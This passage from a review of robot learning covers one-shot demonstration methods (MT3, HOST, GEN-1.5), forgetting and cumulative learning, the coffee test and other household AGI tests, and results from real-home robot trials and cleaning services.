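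A person can talk a robot through a task only if the robot can already do each step. The person usually has to demonstrate any movement that is new to the robot. Three recent experiments tested how much a robot can learn from a single demonstration.

Dreczkowski and colleagues at Imperial College London taught one robot arm 1,000 everyday tasks in 17 hours. Their method, MT3, stores every demonstration. When someone asks for a task, it finds the stored demonstration that best matches the request and the shape and position of the object. It then moves the gripper to the same position relative to the object as in that demonstration and replays the recorded motion.

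In *HOST*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduce a network of the same name that learns a task from a video of a person doing it with their own hands. The network estimates how much of the task the robot has completed, predicts what the robot's cameras should see next, and chooses movements to produce that view. The researchers first trained it on 193,462 robot recordings of 229 tasks and on 5,847 videos of people. They then tested it on 50 tasks that needed skills missing from this data, with 20 attempts at each. On some of these tasks, they also compared it with ordinary models that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on 50 remote-controlled demonstrations of each task.

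The third system is GEN-1.5, from the company Generalist AI. In *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, a demonstration lasts 3 to 12 seconds and goes into the model's short-term memory, which holds 30 seconds. The company tested the model on ten short tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of a wallet. It also tried training the model a little more, on about 50 demonstrations.

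| Method | Lesson for each task | Success | With new objects | Earlier skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT3 | 1 demonstration | 78% | 68% | Stored separately |
| HOST | 1 video of a person | 62% | About 4 points lower | Kept |
| Best fine-tuned model in the HOST comparison | 50 demonstrations | 56% | No figure | 43% of earlier performance left |
| GEN-1.5, no extra training | 1 demonstration | 59% | No figure | Network unchanged |
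| GEN-1.5, brief extra training | About 50 demonstrations | 83% | No figure | No figure |

The success rates come from different tasks, so they don't show which method is best. The comparison between HOST and the fine-tuned model is fairer because both attempted the same tasks. Collecting the demonstrations and fine-tuning a model took four to five hours per task, whereas HOST took 29 seconds on average. *One-shot Human Video-Guided Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a related system that lets an existing model learn from a single human video.

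MT3 handles a new object as if it were the one in the demonstration. This works well for wiping a surface or picking up a mug, where the right movement is much the same every time, but badly when a small feature matters. For instance, the system sometimes failed to detect a kettle's spout and lined the gripper up back to front. MT3 also had trouble with plugs and small keys, because it can't detect or correct errors once the replay has started.

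HOST can adjust during a task. When somebody moved an object partway through, its success rate fell by only about 9 percentage points. But a video doesn't show how hard a person is gripping, so a family could use one to show HOST where the wine glasses go, but not how lightly to hold them.

In these tests, showing a robot a new task worked much better than describing it. The best models that received only a verbal instruction for the new tasks scored 45 points lower than HOST. This makes sense because, as Generalist AI points out, it's far easier to show someone how to fit two Lego bricks together than to explain it in words.

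A rule is quicker to teach in words than by demonstration. A video of a family leaving three knives out of the dishwasher doesn't show whether they did so because of the handles, the length or the brand. Words were also quicker in Turing's comparison with rewards and punishments. Laird and his co-authors were right to ask for a robot that learns from both words and demonstrations, and a household robot would need to combine the two in the same lesson.

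### Is deep learning the core method?

In 2017, Laird and colleagues expected this kind of learning, called interactive task learning, to combine many abilities, including language, reasoning, planning and memory. They did not expect deep learning, the training of large neural networks, to be its core method. They reasoned that a robot has to learn from every instruction, while deep learning relied on repeated practice over large datasets.

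They were right about the deep learning of the time. Fine-tuning a network for hours on 50 demonstrations is very different from learning through conversation with a teacher, and it damages what the network has already learned. Dreczkowski and colleagues also found that MT3 did better with three demonstrations per task than any alternative did with 50. All the alternatives used a trained network for at least part of the movement. But the researchers expect networks to overtake MT3 once there is enough data.

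Laird and his co-authors didn't anticipate that a network can do its slow learning in advance. After enough training, it can learn a new task from one example in its input, without any change to the network. Researchers call this in-context learning, which first became prominent in language models. HOST's developers trained their network to do it with robot movements. Generalist AI reports that GEN-1.5 could do it without any training for that purpose.

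The systems that learn fastest from a demonstration are therefore now built around deep learning, although the lesson itself no longer involves the kind of training that Laird's group had ruled out. Even the extra training for GEN-1.5 is very light, since ten steps change the network's internal values by less than 0.15%. The company compares this to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows".

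That comparison matters because Chollet's definition of intelligence takes into account everything a system had before the lesson. GEN-1.5 had been training for more than eight months on activities in homes, warehouses and factories. Its ability to learn from a few seconds of demonstration is useful, but it may reflect the size of its training more than how efficiently it learns. Rosie started with far less, and everything it started with was in a list that anyone could read.

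A general-purpose model can now do some of this without being trained to control robots. In *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2026) connected GPT-6 Astra to a robot arm through software that checks and carries out its commands. Without a demonstration, the model failed all three attempts to pick up a red towel. With one video of a person doing it, the model succeeded in two of three attempts, and the results for picking up a notebook were the same. When the task was to unscrew a bottle cap, the model failed all three attempts without a demonstration, succeeded in two with a video of a robot doing it, and succeeded in all three when it also had the robot's recorded movements.

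Three attempts are too few to give a reliable success rate, but they suggest that the model can work out what to do from a video and has more trouble with precise contact. It's also very slow. Even with the video, the towel attempts took 19 minutes on average, while a robot shouldn't keep its teacher waiting for even a few seconds.

Conversation is still a weak point. Rosie asks about goals, next steps and words it doesn't know. HOST can recognise that a task is new and ask for a video, but it doesn't ask what the person in the video was trying to achieve.

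### Keeping old skills

Training a network on a new task changes the same internal values that its earlier skills depend on, so the network can lose those skills. This loss is called catastrophic forgetting.

Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting on real robots in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* They used five one-armed tasks and five two-armed tasks, with 300 to 500 demonstrations of each task. They scored the robot from 0 to 100 by how many steps of a task it completed. After training on the five one-armed tasks in turn, the robot scored 85 on the last task, 20 on the first and 0 on the second.

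To prevent forgetting, the researchers mixed some recordings of the old tasks into the training for each new one, a method called experience replay. The average score after all five tasks rose from 31.4 to 97.2. Keeping 2% of the recordings was enough to prevent nearly all the forgetting.

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports similar results in simulation. Large pretrained models forgot much less than small ones when they could revisit 2% of the old data. Without that data, the large models forgot a lot, but a little retraining restored the lost skills. Zhu and colleagues think that simulated tests make forgetting look milder than it is, because the tasks resemble each other and may overlap with the models' earlier training. Both groups agree that a robot should keep some record of its earlier training.

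HOST and MT3 avoid the problem by storing the lessons outside the network and leaving the network unchanged. When a task comes up again, HOST can retrieve the old video and do about as well as it does with a new recording. Finding the right video may become harder as the collection grows, since two tasks can look and sound very similar.

### Learning from many lessons

Cumulative learning requires a robot to keep its old skills and to need less teaching on later tasks because of earlier lessons. A robot could remember a thousand tasks and still need as much help with the next one as it did with the first.

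MT3 is close to this description. It learned each of its thousand tasks from one demonstration, and Dreczkowski and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't share knowledge between tasks. But in a smaller experiment, the system succeeded more often with unfamiliar objects when it had examples of more objects to choose from, because it was more likely to find a good match.

Zhu and colleagues found better evidence that learning one task can help with another. With experience replay, a robot that had already learned other tasks scored about 10 points higher on a new one, on average, than a robot that had learned only that task. Much of the gain on the one-armed tasks seems to come from a single task, on which a robot trained separately scored 52 and the experienced robot finished with 96. Both robots received the same number of demonstrations. An experienced robot could probably also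 manage with fewer, but the researchers didn't test this.

Skills can also carry over from one robot body to another. Physical Intelligence had recorded laundry folding on small robots but never on a larger, heavier one. Its π0.7 model folded shirts on the larger robot 80% of the time, about the same as expert human operators using that robot for the task for the first time. Michigan Public's *'Self-aware' robots can learn complex tasks by watching humans* describes Swiss robots that copied a person tossing a ball into a container and could then pass the skill on to other robots. A family might therefore benefit from lessons that somebody else had given to another robot.

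GEN-1.5 can combine two demonstrations. Generalist AI gave it one of unzipping a pencil pouch and another of taking money out of it. The robot did both in a row, with linking movements that neither demonstration contained. But the demonstrations have to fit into GEN-1.5's 30 seconds of memory, so it can combine only a few short ones at a time.

Some systems build a library of skills, as Rosie did, but use a language model to write the programs. *SkillComposer* (2026) describes one that saves programs that worked so it can reuse them in later tasks. *Robotic Ultra-Long-Horizon Manipulation Skills via Human-guided Lifelong Code Generation* (2025) describes another, LYRA, which turns a person's corrections into reusable skills. It extends those skills over later sessions while preserving what they could already do. LYRA succeeded 93% of the time in simulated and real tests, and its developers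 report a 42% improvement in how efficiently it used corrections.

LYRA comes closest to what cumulative learning requires, because corrections are a form of teaching and it needs to use them well. But using corrections efficiently doesn't mean that earlier lessons reduce the number needed. Rosie could reuse words and whole tasks, but Mininger and Laird say that what it learned about performing a task transferred only to variations of that task.

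Robots can thus retain many lessons. There is some evidence that earlier lessons improve later results, but much weaker evidence that they shorten later teaching. The reported results include no direct comparison between an experienced robot and a fresh copy without those lessons, although a laboratory can copy a network as many times as it needs.

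## The household task as a test of general intelligence

The best-known household test of general intelligence, making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, began as a prediction that no robot would ever manage it.

### From Wozniak's remark to the coffee test

In July 2007, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak told a Brazilian technology magazine that each robot would do one thing well, but that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee". Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007), a blog post from the same month, quotes him at length. He listed steps such as opening the door, going the wrong way, turning back, finding the kitchen and spotting what might be a coffee machine. He said that a person takes 10 or 20 years to learn all this, and that nobody could program it because you have to watch how other people make coffee.

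The blog Charcoal Design replied that a visitor finds the kitchen in seconds, and that a task can be very complex without being impossible to program. Deep Blue never learned chess the way Kasparov did. Its programmers learned from its mistakes and improved the program. The disagreement still matters for the test because, if Wozniak was right, any robot that can make coffee in a strange house must have learned a great deal for itself, whereas if the blog was right, the robot's makers may have done the learning.

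J. Storrs Hall, a scientist who writes about AI, turned the remark into a test at the 2009 workshop that also produced the preschool and school scenarios. He gives the rules in Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*. The robot starts at the front door of an ordinary house or flat. It has to knock or ring, explain itself to the householder and go in once invited. It must then find the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, make coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the robot's makers and no special knowledge of robots. The robot may ask questions, and must do so to find out whether the householder takes milk and sugar, but nobody may physically help it.

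Hall called this a "pons asinorum", or bridge of asses, a traditional name for an early theorem in Euclid that weak students couldn't get past. On that description, making coffee is only the first obstacle, so a robot that can't do it is far from general intelligence, but success wouldn't show that a robot has it. Adams and colleagues, including Hall, made a much bigger claim in 2012, when they published nearly the same rules and called the task a "Turing test equivalent for embodied AGI".

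Goertzel's shorter version, which MIRI quotes, leaves out the householder and specifies an average American house, where the robot has to work out for itself what the buttons on the coffee machine do. Many people now credit the test to Wozniak, as Scientific American notes, although he had only said that no robot would ever do this. He later seems to have warmed to the idea. Assembly Magazine reports that he challenged entrepreneurs to build a robot that could walk into his house and brew a perfect cup of coffee, and thought it a good goal for a 15-year-old inventor.

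### What making coffee involves

The robot first has to find the coffee by guessing where people keep it, opening cupboards and remembering what it has already seen. The householder may help by pointing and saying that the coffee is in "that cabinet over there", but then the robot has to work out from the gesture which cupboard they mean. Meanwhile, it has to avoid bumping into people, furniture and pets.

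It also has to recognise the coffee, which may be in a labelled jar, an old biscuit tin or a paper bag and looks much like cocoa powder.

The equipment may be unfamiliar to the robot or missing a part. Adams and colleagues point out that a drip pot works without its top but a percolator doesn't. A robot might work this out by imagining where the hot water will go, or by generalising from other pots it has seen. Pouring is a separate problem, because the robot has to keep adjusting as an unfamiliar pot empties into an unfamiliar cup.

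The robot will also run into problems, which it should notice and respond to sensibly. Wozniak's imaginary robot takes a wrong turn and goes back. Adams and colleagues add that it may have knocked on the wrong door, or that the householder may be out or may not want it in the house.

Hall thinks using all these abilities together is harder than having any one of them. In an ordinary robotics experiment, a researcher defines the problem, for example by putting a mug on a table and telling the robot to pick it up. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the robot has to find problems itself, such as a lack of filter papers, and then solve them.

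In Foresight Institute's *AI*, he makes a related distinction between skills, such as pouring coffee, and "meta-skills", such as recognising which skill the situation requires. He treats the test only as shorthand for how complex and adaptable a robot has to be, and thinks another chore would work as well as making coffee.

### Why researchers choose homes

Factories and roads are also physical places, but people have arranged them to be predictable. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus argues that a general-purpose domestic robot needs far more intelligence than a self-driving car. Engineers build roads much the same way from town to town, whereas every home is different and has its own safety risks. Homes are also cluttered, and a kettle that is behind the toaster today may be in the sink tomorrow.

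People rarely say everything they want done in their homes. In *The Tong Test*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2024) imagine a robot that finds a hundred-dollar bill on the floor beside a spilled cup of coffee. If its owner has told it to clean up, it should wipe up the coffee and save the bill, even though nobody mentioned money.

Household tasks are also easy for people, which makes the comparison with humans simple. Hall guesses that a 10-year-old who spent a week watching and practising in various homes could then make coffee in the vast majority of other homes. The coffee test therefore avoids a problem with Nilsson's employment test, which is that no one person could do all the jobs it covers.

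An intelligent person can still fail the test. Someone from a place where nobody drinks coffee, for example, might not know what an espresso machine is for. Hall's rules are fairer to that person than Goertzel's, because they allow questions.

### Larger and smaller versions

In another post for the Foresight Institute, Hall calls making coffee a special case of Nilsson's employment test, and says that one of Nilsson's sample jobs, "maid and housekeeping cleaner", includes it. If so, a robot must be able to make coffee to do all the jobs on Nilsson's list, but making coffee shows only that it can do a small part of one of them. This fits the comparison with the bridge of asses much better than the one with the Turing test.

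Gary Marcus proposed a broader test in 2022, when he offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AGI wouldn't arrive by 2029. One of his five tasks was to work as a competent cook in "any old random kitchen" (Wadhwa, 2022). A cook has to make many dishes, adapt to the ingredients in the fridge and have everything ready at the same time, so a machine that can only make coffee would fail.

Marcus's terms don't require the system to cook, though. Musk would win if a single system managed three of the five tasks, and the other four involve films, novels, computer code and mathematical proofs. A reader of Marcus's newsletter objected to the cooking task because AGI might exist by 2029 and still fail it for lack of dexterous hardware. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage left physical tasks out of their later bet, partly because they didn't want it to depend on unpredictable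 advances in hardware.

Matthew Barnett deals with hardware more neatly in *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), a question he wrote for the forecasting site Metaculus. Manifold reproduces his conditions under the same title. A single system has to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems and assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people. The robotics condition applies to the system "when equipped with appropriate actuators", so a system doesn't fail just because its robotic hands are inadequate. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected a system to meet all four conditions in about October 2033.

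Building the model Ferrari takes finer finger work than making coffee, but less searching and guessing. The parts come in a box, the instructions list every step, and the robot's developers can buy the same kit and practise for a year. A single demonstration is enough, so a robot that succeeds once in a hundred attempts could meet the condition. Barnett guards against a collection of narrow programs by requiring the system to be unified. It should, for example, be able to report its progress and name the parts while it builds the car.

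The Tong test, from Song-Chun Zhu's group in Beijing, is much broader. "Tong" is the Chinese word for "general". Peng and colleagues ask why 101 tasks should make a system general if 100 don't. They conclude that no fixed number is enough, and that a general system must be able to do infinitely many tasks that nobody has defined in advance. But the same reasoning would show that no number of grains makes a heap of sand. A tester can't set infinitely many tasks, but can draw a few from a very large range after the machine is finished, and the results are then evidence about the tasks that weren't drawn.

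Their definition of a task is more useful. They write it as

T = (φ_initial, φ_target),

where each φ is a set of possible states of the world. A set is needed because a home is never in exactly the same state twice. "Make coffee" can start from any state in which the householder wants coffee and has none, and can end in any state with a full cup in front of them, wherever the spoons happen to be. Formally, a state s belongs to the set if each relevant feature f_i(s) has the required value t_i. This also gives a clear way to describe an unstated preference. The householder's real target includes features that they never mentioned, such as the good mug still being in one piece.

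Peng and colleagues also want a machine to understand causes, to have values that match people's and to set its own tasks. It should respond to a crying baby even if nobody trained it to, and should hesitate when a small child asks it for sharp scissors. The coffee test covers little of this, since the tester gives the robot its task.

The Tong test has less definite criteria for passing. According to NeuroLogica Blog's *Tong Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), it describes features of AGI but doesn't quite lay out an operational test. Goertzel is unconvinced by any single test. In Mindplex's *This test is useful*, he calls such tests "useful tools to play with", because nobody can measure general intelligence as precisely as temperature. His reservation also applies to the coffee test, which he helped make famous.

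Zhu's group does its testing in a virtual world. In a 2026 interview, Zhu said the group's virtual child, Tong Tong, started with a table of toys and moved on to a room, an apartment and eventually a town. *TongSIM* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents the group's simulator, which has 115 indoor scenes. In one of its tests, an agent must clear up paper balls scattered over several rooms. People always finished, while an agent trained by trial and error finished 60% of the time. The agent got stuck in narrow gaps and had trouble moving between rooms. It could perceive only a square about two metres across, so its score is weak evidence of what the best current models could do.

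A simulator also makes some steps easier than they are in a real kitchen. In TongSIM, predefined "placement points" automatically align a cup under a water dispenser. A real robot has to align the cup itself, and can spill the coffee if it gets this wrong.

### Passing and failing for the wrong reasons

A robot trained only to make coffee, in thousands of kitchens with hundreds of machines, might well pass Hall's test and be unable to make toast. Hall anticipated this objection and answered it on economic grounds. Programming the movements for every coffeemaker would cost far too much, and anyone who only wanted coffee would find it "much cheaper simply to build a coffeemaker into the robot". The only economical approach would be a robot that could learn any similar chore. Adams and colleagues concluded that the test would be extremely difficult to cheat.

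This was a good argument in 2009, when each program had to be written by hand. It is weaker now that a network can learn the movements from recordings. It also depends on the company wanting cheap coffee, and a company might gladly overpay to announce that it had passed the coffee test. IBM didn't need an economical way to play chess when it built Deep Blue. The specialist would still have to cope with strange kitchens, which is some evidence of general ability. But the householder could test whether it can learn "any similar domestic chore" just by asking it to make toast.

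A robot could also pass because its makers had mapped the house. This is harder if the householder has no connection to them, but the makers could still have practised in an identical flat or found the floor plan in a property listing. The organisers can prevent most of this by choosing the homes after the makers have handed over the robot.

Hidden remote control is harder to exclude, and Hall's rules don't clearly forbid it. They forbid physical assistance, but an operator in another city never touches the robot. Ten seconds of remote control when the robot is stuck would be harder to detect than control throughout the task, and might matter just as much, because getting unstuck is one of the hardest parts.

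The opposite mistake is to fail a machine that has the right plan but can't grip the jar. Testers can check whether the machine's hands caused the failure by repeating the test with better ones.

### Claude with human hands

A person in London did this informally with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. They acted as the model's body in their own flat, sending it photographs from their phone, starting in the corridor, and the model typed instructions for them to follow. The model had no map of the flat, but the person could handle physical tasks such as opening jars.

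The model had trouble finding the kitchen and seemed to lose track of which doors it had ruled out. Once there, it mistook a saucepan for a kettle, a blue mug for a black French press, and cocoa powder for the instant coffee next to it. The flat had a kettle, but on a counter that the model never asked to see, so it decided to boil water in the saucepan. It then misjudged where the pan was and gave instructions for lighting a different burner. In the end, the person gave up and moved the pan.

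The coffee was drinkable once the person added milk and sugar, which the model hadn't asked about. The person also helped in small ways throughout, such as lighting the stove without making the model explain how the lighter worked. One reader of the person's account counted three mistakes that the model couldn't have recovered from alone.

The main errors were failures of search and recognition, not dexterity. The person noticed that the model repeatedly behaved as if anything it hadn't seen didn't exist. It used only the objects in the photographs when it could have asked to look around the whole room. This was partly due to the set-up, because the model saw only a few still pictures, while someone walking down a corridor sees every door on the way without trying.

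Newer models have done better, though not consistently, when other people repeated the experiment at home. Gemini 3 Pro made no serious mistakes in a small, tidy flat. GPT-5.5 took six minutes, and its only plausible failure was having the tap turned on before the kettle was opened. But someone who tried Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 reported that both failed badly. In one attempt, the model repeatedly identified the wrong button as the power switch, then concluded that the espresso machine was broken.

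The homes and helpers differed, so the results don't rank the models. A proper comparison would also put a person in the model's place, and the gap between the two might be smaller than one expects. A technician who gives remote support for industrial equipment recalled taking 20 minutes to discover that a cable was missing.

### A combined test

The protocol below combines these proposals with the ideas about teaching and cumulative learning. It is not an established test, and its numbers are only examples. The organisers take the robot from its makers, who can't change it afterwards, and send it to homes it has never seen. In each home, the householder picks several chores and teaches them to the robot one after another.

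| Condition | Example of a rule | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen homes | The organisers choose 20 homes after the handover | Maps and practice in the same kitchen |
| Tasks chosen late | Each householder picks four chores on the day | A coffee specialist, or a separate program for each listed task |
| An untrained teacher | Only the householder may teach | Engineers who reprogram the robot or know how to phrase things for it |
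| Limited instruction | Ten minutes of talk and one demonstration for each chore | Hundreds of demonstrations, or a night of retraining |
| Later tasks that depend on earlier ones | The last chore reuses facts and skills from the first three | A robot that forgets, or learns every chore from scratch |
| No hidden operator | The software runs on computers that the organisers control | Remote control, including brief rescues |

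A family might first teach the robot to make coffee the way they like it. They could then ask it to take breakfast up to a grandmother, who drinks her coffee weaker and from the blue cup, and later to wash up and put everything away. For comparison, a fresh copy of the robot gets only the last lesson. The chores should depend on at least one fact that no robot could know in advance, such as which cup belongs to whom.

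A perfect score in 20 homes supports only a modest conclusion. If a robot succeeds in a randomly chosen home with probability p, its chance of succeeding in 20 homes in a row is p²⁰. For p = 0.86, that is about 5%, so a robot with a perfect score might still fail in about one home in seven. To rule out a failure rate above about one in twenty with similar confidence, the organisers would need roughly 60 homes without a failure. One success on video, which would be enough for Barnett's Ferrari task, is much weaker evidence.

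If the robot fails, two further trials can help to show why. In the first, a person operates the same robot by remote control. If the operator can make the coffee, the robot's arms and cameras are good enough, and the fault lies in how the robot uses them. In the second, the robot instructs a human helper, who follows the instructions literally and doesn't volunteer anything. A robot that succeeds this way but fails on its own can plan the task but has trouble with the movements. If its instructions lead the helper to pick up cocoa instead of coffee, the robot would have failed even with better hands.

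## What robots have done in real homes

The best evidence about household robots comes from trials in homes the robot has never seen, where researchers count failures as well as successes to find out how often it succeeds. Shared benchmarks in simulation come next, since every team attempts the same tasks under the same rules, but no real objects can break. Paid cleaning services rank third because they work in real homes, but a person may be controlling the robot. The weakest evidence is a video that a company has chosen to publish. A video of a robot making a bed, for example, shows only that it has done so at least once.

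### Figure's trial in 30 homes

Figure, a Californian company that builds humanoid robots, rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test its model Helix 2.5 and published the results in September 2026. The robots had to put away toys, make beds and fold towels.

The scoring was strict. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese report on the trial, explains that a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the first task. A half-made bed earned no credit, and any attempt in which a person stepped in for safety counted as a failure. Figure used one version of the model for each task and didn't adjust it between homes.

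To keep familiar objects out of the test, the company also set aside the toys, towels and bedding beforehand, and an AI model and then human reviewers checked that none appeared in the training data for the three tasks. The sofas and beds were the ones already in each home. According to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次「空手」进陌生人家* (2026), the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, and at least once in every home.

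The average covers tasks with very different success rates. *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean* (Hart, 2026) reports 67% for making beds and 40% for tidying toys.

Figure prefers to compare Helix 2.5 with a second model that had the same design and the same training on the three tasks but succeeded only 9% of the time. Helix 2.5 had first trained on Index, the company's huge collection of videos of people doing everyday things. This is good evidence that the videos helped. But the second model had no earlier training, so the comparison doesn't show that the videos are better preparation than, say, the images and text that most such models start from.

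Figure's previous model, Helix 02, needed training data from the place where it would work. With half as much training on the tasks themselves, Helix 2.5 did about as well in 30 unfamiliar homes as Helix 02 had in one familiar place.

Before the trial, Figure had taught the robots outside these homes to tidy, make beds and fold towels. The trial measured whether those skills carried over to new rooms and objects. A family would want that, but would also want to explain, for example, that the blue towels go in the guest bathroom. The trial did not test whether the robots could learn from such instructions, because nobody taught them anything during it.

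Speed also varied a lot. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes videos in which the robot took about a minute and a half to tidy a living room, with a person handing it the basket, but more than five minutes to fold four towels. When it failed to grasp the last toy, it tried again from another angle. Recovering from such mistakes is part of what Wozniak thought a robot would never manage in a strange house.

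A success rate of 56% is impressive for a robot that has never seen the room, but it is low for a household. If a family asked for four chores, and each had an independent 56% chance of success, the robot would complete all four about one time in ten. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

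### Training in more homes

Physical Intelligence had already tested its robots in unfamiliar homes in 2025. The company said this mattered because developers usually design impressive robot demonstrations for one specific place, and often collect the training data there too.

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of two kinds of wheeled, two-armed robot in three homes that were not in the training data. The robots put dishes in a sink, clothes in a laundry basket and items in a drawer. A person gave only a general command, such as "place the dishes in the sink", and the model worked out the steps. Each chore took roughly two to five minutes, and the researchers averaged the results of ten trials for each task in each home.

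The researchers report that the robots succeeded consistently. But their scoring was more lenient than Figure's, because a robot that put half the dishes in the sink got about 50%. Three homes are also too few to show how often the robots would fail in other homes.

Black and colleagues trained versions of the model on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations and tested them in mock homes. Each version was trained on the same number of distinct examples, so any improvement had to come from the variety of places. Performance generally rose with the number of locations.

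The researchers then trained another version on data from the test homes, and it did no better than the version trained on 104 other locations. So for these chores, the model had largely overcome the disadvantage of being in an unfamiliar home, and most of its remaining mistakes must have had some other cause.

Besides data from a variety of homes, the full model learned from web images, other kinds of robot and laboratory tasks. A version without this broader training did much worse, even when its data came from the homes where the researchers tested it.

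Ai and colleagues also tested the later model π0.7, which can learn a new chore from spoken coaching, in four kitchens and two bedrooms that it had never seen. They gave it 14 sequences of three to six instructions, and it followed far more of them correctly than π0.5 had. Across all their experiments, the model often succeeded more than 90% of the time at tasks in its training data. It succeeded 60% to 80% of the time at new tasks, or at familiar tasks on a new robot.

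Ai and colleagues admit that they can't always tell which tasks are new. Their recordings contain so many scenes that a robot may already have done something similar under a different label or as part of another task. They argue that generalisation consists of recombining old skills, and that the practical benefit is the same either way. But whether a task is new matters if general intelligence means learning efficiently, as Chollet thinks, because a robot that has already practised most of a task has little left to learn.

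The company's commercial plans also suggest that robots still need preparation for a particular job. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets other companies train its latest models further on recordings from their own robots. It says these models greatly reduce the data and effort needed for a new task or setting. This is useful to a business with engineers, but a family can't be expected to upload training data before asking a robot to make breakfast.

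### The BEHAVIOR challenge

Figure and Physical Intelligence each chose their own chores, homes and scoring, so nobody can rank their models by comparing the results. The BEHAVIOR challenge, organised by researchers at Stanford University, gives every team the same chores, but it runs entirely in simulation.

The 2025 challenge had 50 long household tasks, such as cooking bacon and putting away Halloween decorations. A robot's score was the average share of each task's goals that it achieved, so an unfinished task could still add to the score. The winning team, which had adapted π0.5, scored about 26%.

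That was far below what π0.5's developers had seen in real homes, but the tasks were longer and much more varied than putting dishes in a sink. Teams had 200 demonstrations of each task to train on, so the challenge measured how well a robot could do chores it had already practised, with the objects in new positions, and not how quickly it could learn a new one. Robot models have improved considerably since then, so a 2025 score is a poor guide to what the best ones could do in December 2026.

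### Robots that make coffee

The coffee test requires a robot to work in an unfamiliar house, search for what it needs, use an unfamiliar machine and account for the householder's preferences. Several robots have done some of these things.

A robot arm with seven joints at the University of Edinburgh does many of the middle steps of the test. *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* (University of Edinburgh, 2025) reports that the arm interprets a verbal request, searches the kitchen for a mug and works out how to open drawers with mechanisms it has never encountered. It then mixes coffee from a jar with water from a kettle, and adjusts if somebody bumps or moves the mug.

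The search and the unfamiliar drawers are the kinds of problem Hall meant when he said the robot should find and solve problems itself. But an arm can't enter a house, find the kitchen or carry the cup to another room. The robot also uses coffee from a jar, so it doesn't have to work out how to use an unfamiliar machine, and it mixes the coffee in a set ratio, whereas Hall's robot has to ask how the householder likes it.

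π0.7 does better on the equipment. It can operate an espresso machine about as well as models that had extra training for that job, and it can press the plunger of a French press although nobody had recorded a robot doing so. These are steps in making coffee rather than attempts at the whole test.

In November 2025, the Californian startup Sunday Robotics showed its wheeled robot, Memo, making espresso and loading a dishwasher. The company trains Memo on recordings of people doing chores in their own homes while wearing gloves that match the robot's hands. Unlike the Edinburgh arm, Memo can move around a home. However, this was a company demonstration, not a test in a stranger's kitchen with an independent householder and a count of failures.

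### Robots for hire

Some people in San Francisco can pay $30 an hour for a humanoid robot to clean their homes. Tau Robotics announced the service in July 2026 as a pilot for up to 1,000 households. According to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, the robots vacuum, clean kitchen counters and take out the rubbish, and each one costs $50,000 to make.

People control the robots remotely for much of this work. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a cleaning that a reporter from MIT Technology Review booked without at first revealing their profession. For many tasks, including making beds and folding laundry, sensors transmit a pilot's movements to the robot, which copies them. Tau's cofounder Cornelia Weinzierl says the robot can already vacuum and mop without human help.

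On the first visit, the robot struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Weinzierl blamed the stalls on heat, which had shut down the pilot's equipment. The second visit went more smoothly, but the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. The reporter found the robots thorough but slow. By November, Tau had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings.

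Tau uses the data from these visits to train models that it hopes will eventually clean without a pilot, so its customers are partly paying to produce demonstrations. This may well be a sensible way to collect data from many different homes, which is the kind of data that helped π0.5. For now, a bed made by a Tau robot is evidence of the pilot's intelligence, because the pilot controls the robot.

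Gatsby, another San Francisco company, launched a cleaning service with humanoid robots in May 2026 and charges $150 per apartment. Hart says the company doesn't make robots and can use machines from different manufacturers. The price doesn't indicate how much of the cleaning the robots do without human help, which may not matter to a customer who only wants a clean apartment.

The company 1X sells its home robot NEO for $20,000, or $499 a month, and plans to make the first American deliveries in 2026. NEO will arrive with what 1X calls basic autonomy. For more complicated tasks, owners can schedule a session in which a remote expert supervises the robot. Salvador points out that buyers then need to know when somebody is connected and what the robot records.

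In China, GigaAI chose the city of Wuhan for home trials of its robot SeeLight S1. China Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) reported in June that robot housekeepers were about to start work in people's homes. The start of a trial doesn't show how well the robot works, so a reader would need the same figures as for Tau: how much of the work the robot did alone, how long it took and how often it failed.

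All these services are still tiny. Hart cites the International Federation of Robotics, which counted about 7,000 humanoids in industrial and professional use in 2025, while manufacturers shipped tens of millions of robot vacuum cleaners. Vacuum cleaners, which still do only one job, are the robots people are most likely to have at home.

### What goes wrong

A robot that fails at a chore may not understand what to do, may forget what it has done, or may be unable to make the right movement. It may also get each step right most of the time but fail because the chore has many steps. The failures in these trials appear to have different causes.

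| Failure | Robot | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away | π0.5 | Memory, or distraction when choosing the next step |
| Struggled with unfamiliar drawer handles | π0.5 | Dexterity |
| Couldn't see a spill because its own arm was in the way | π0.5 | Perception and memory |
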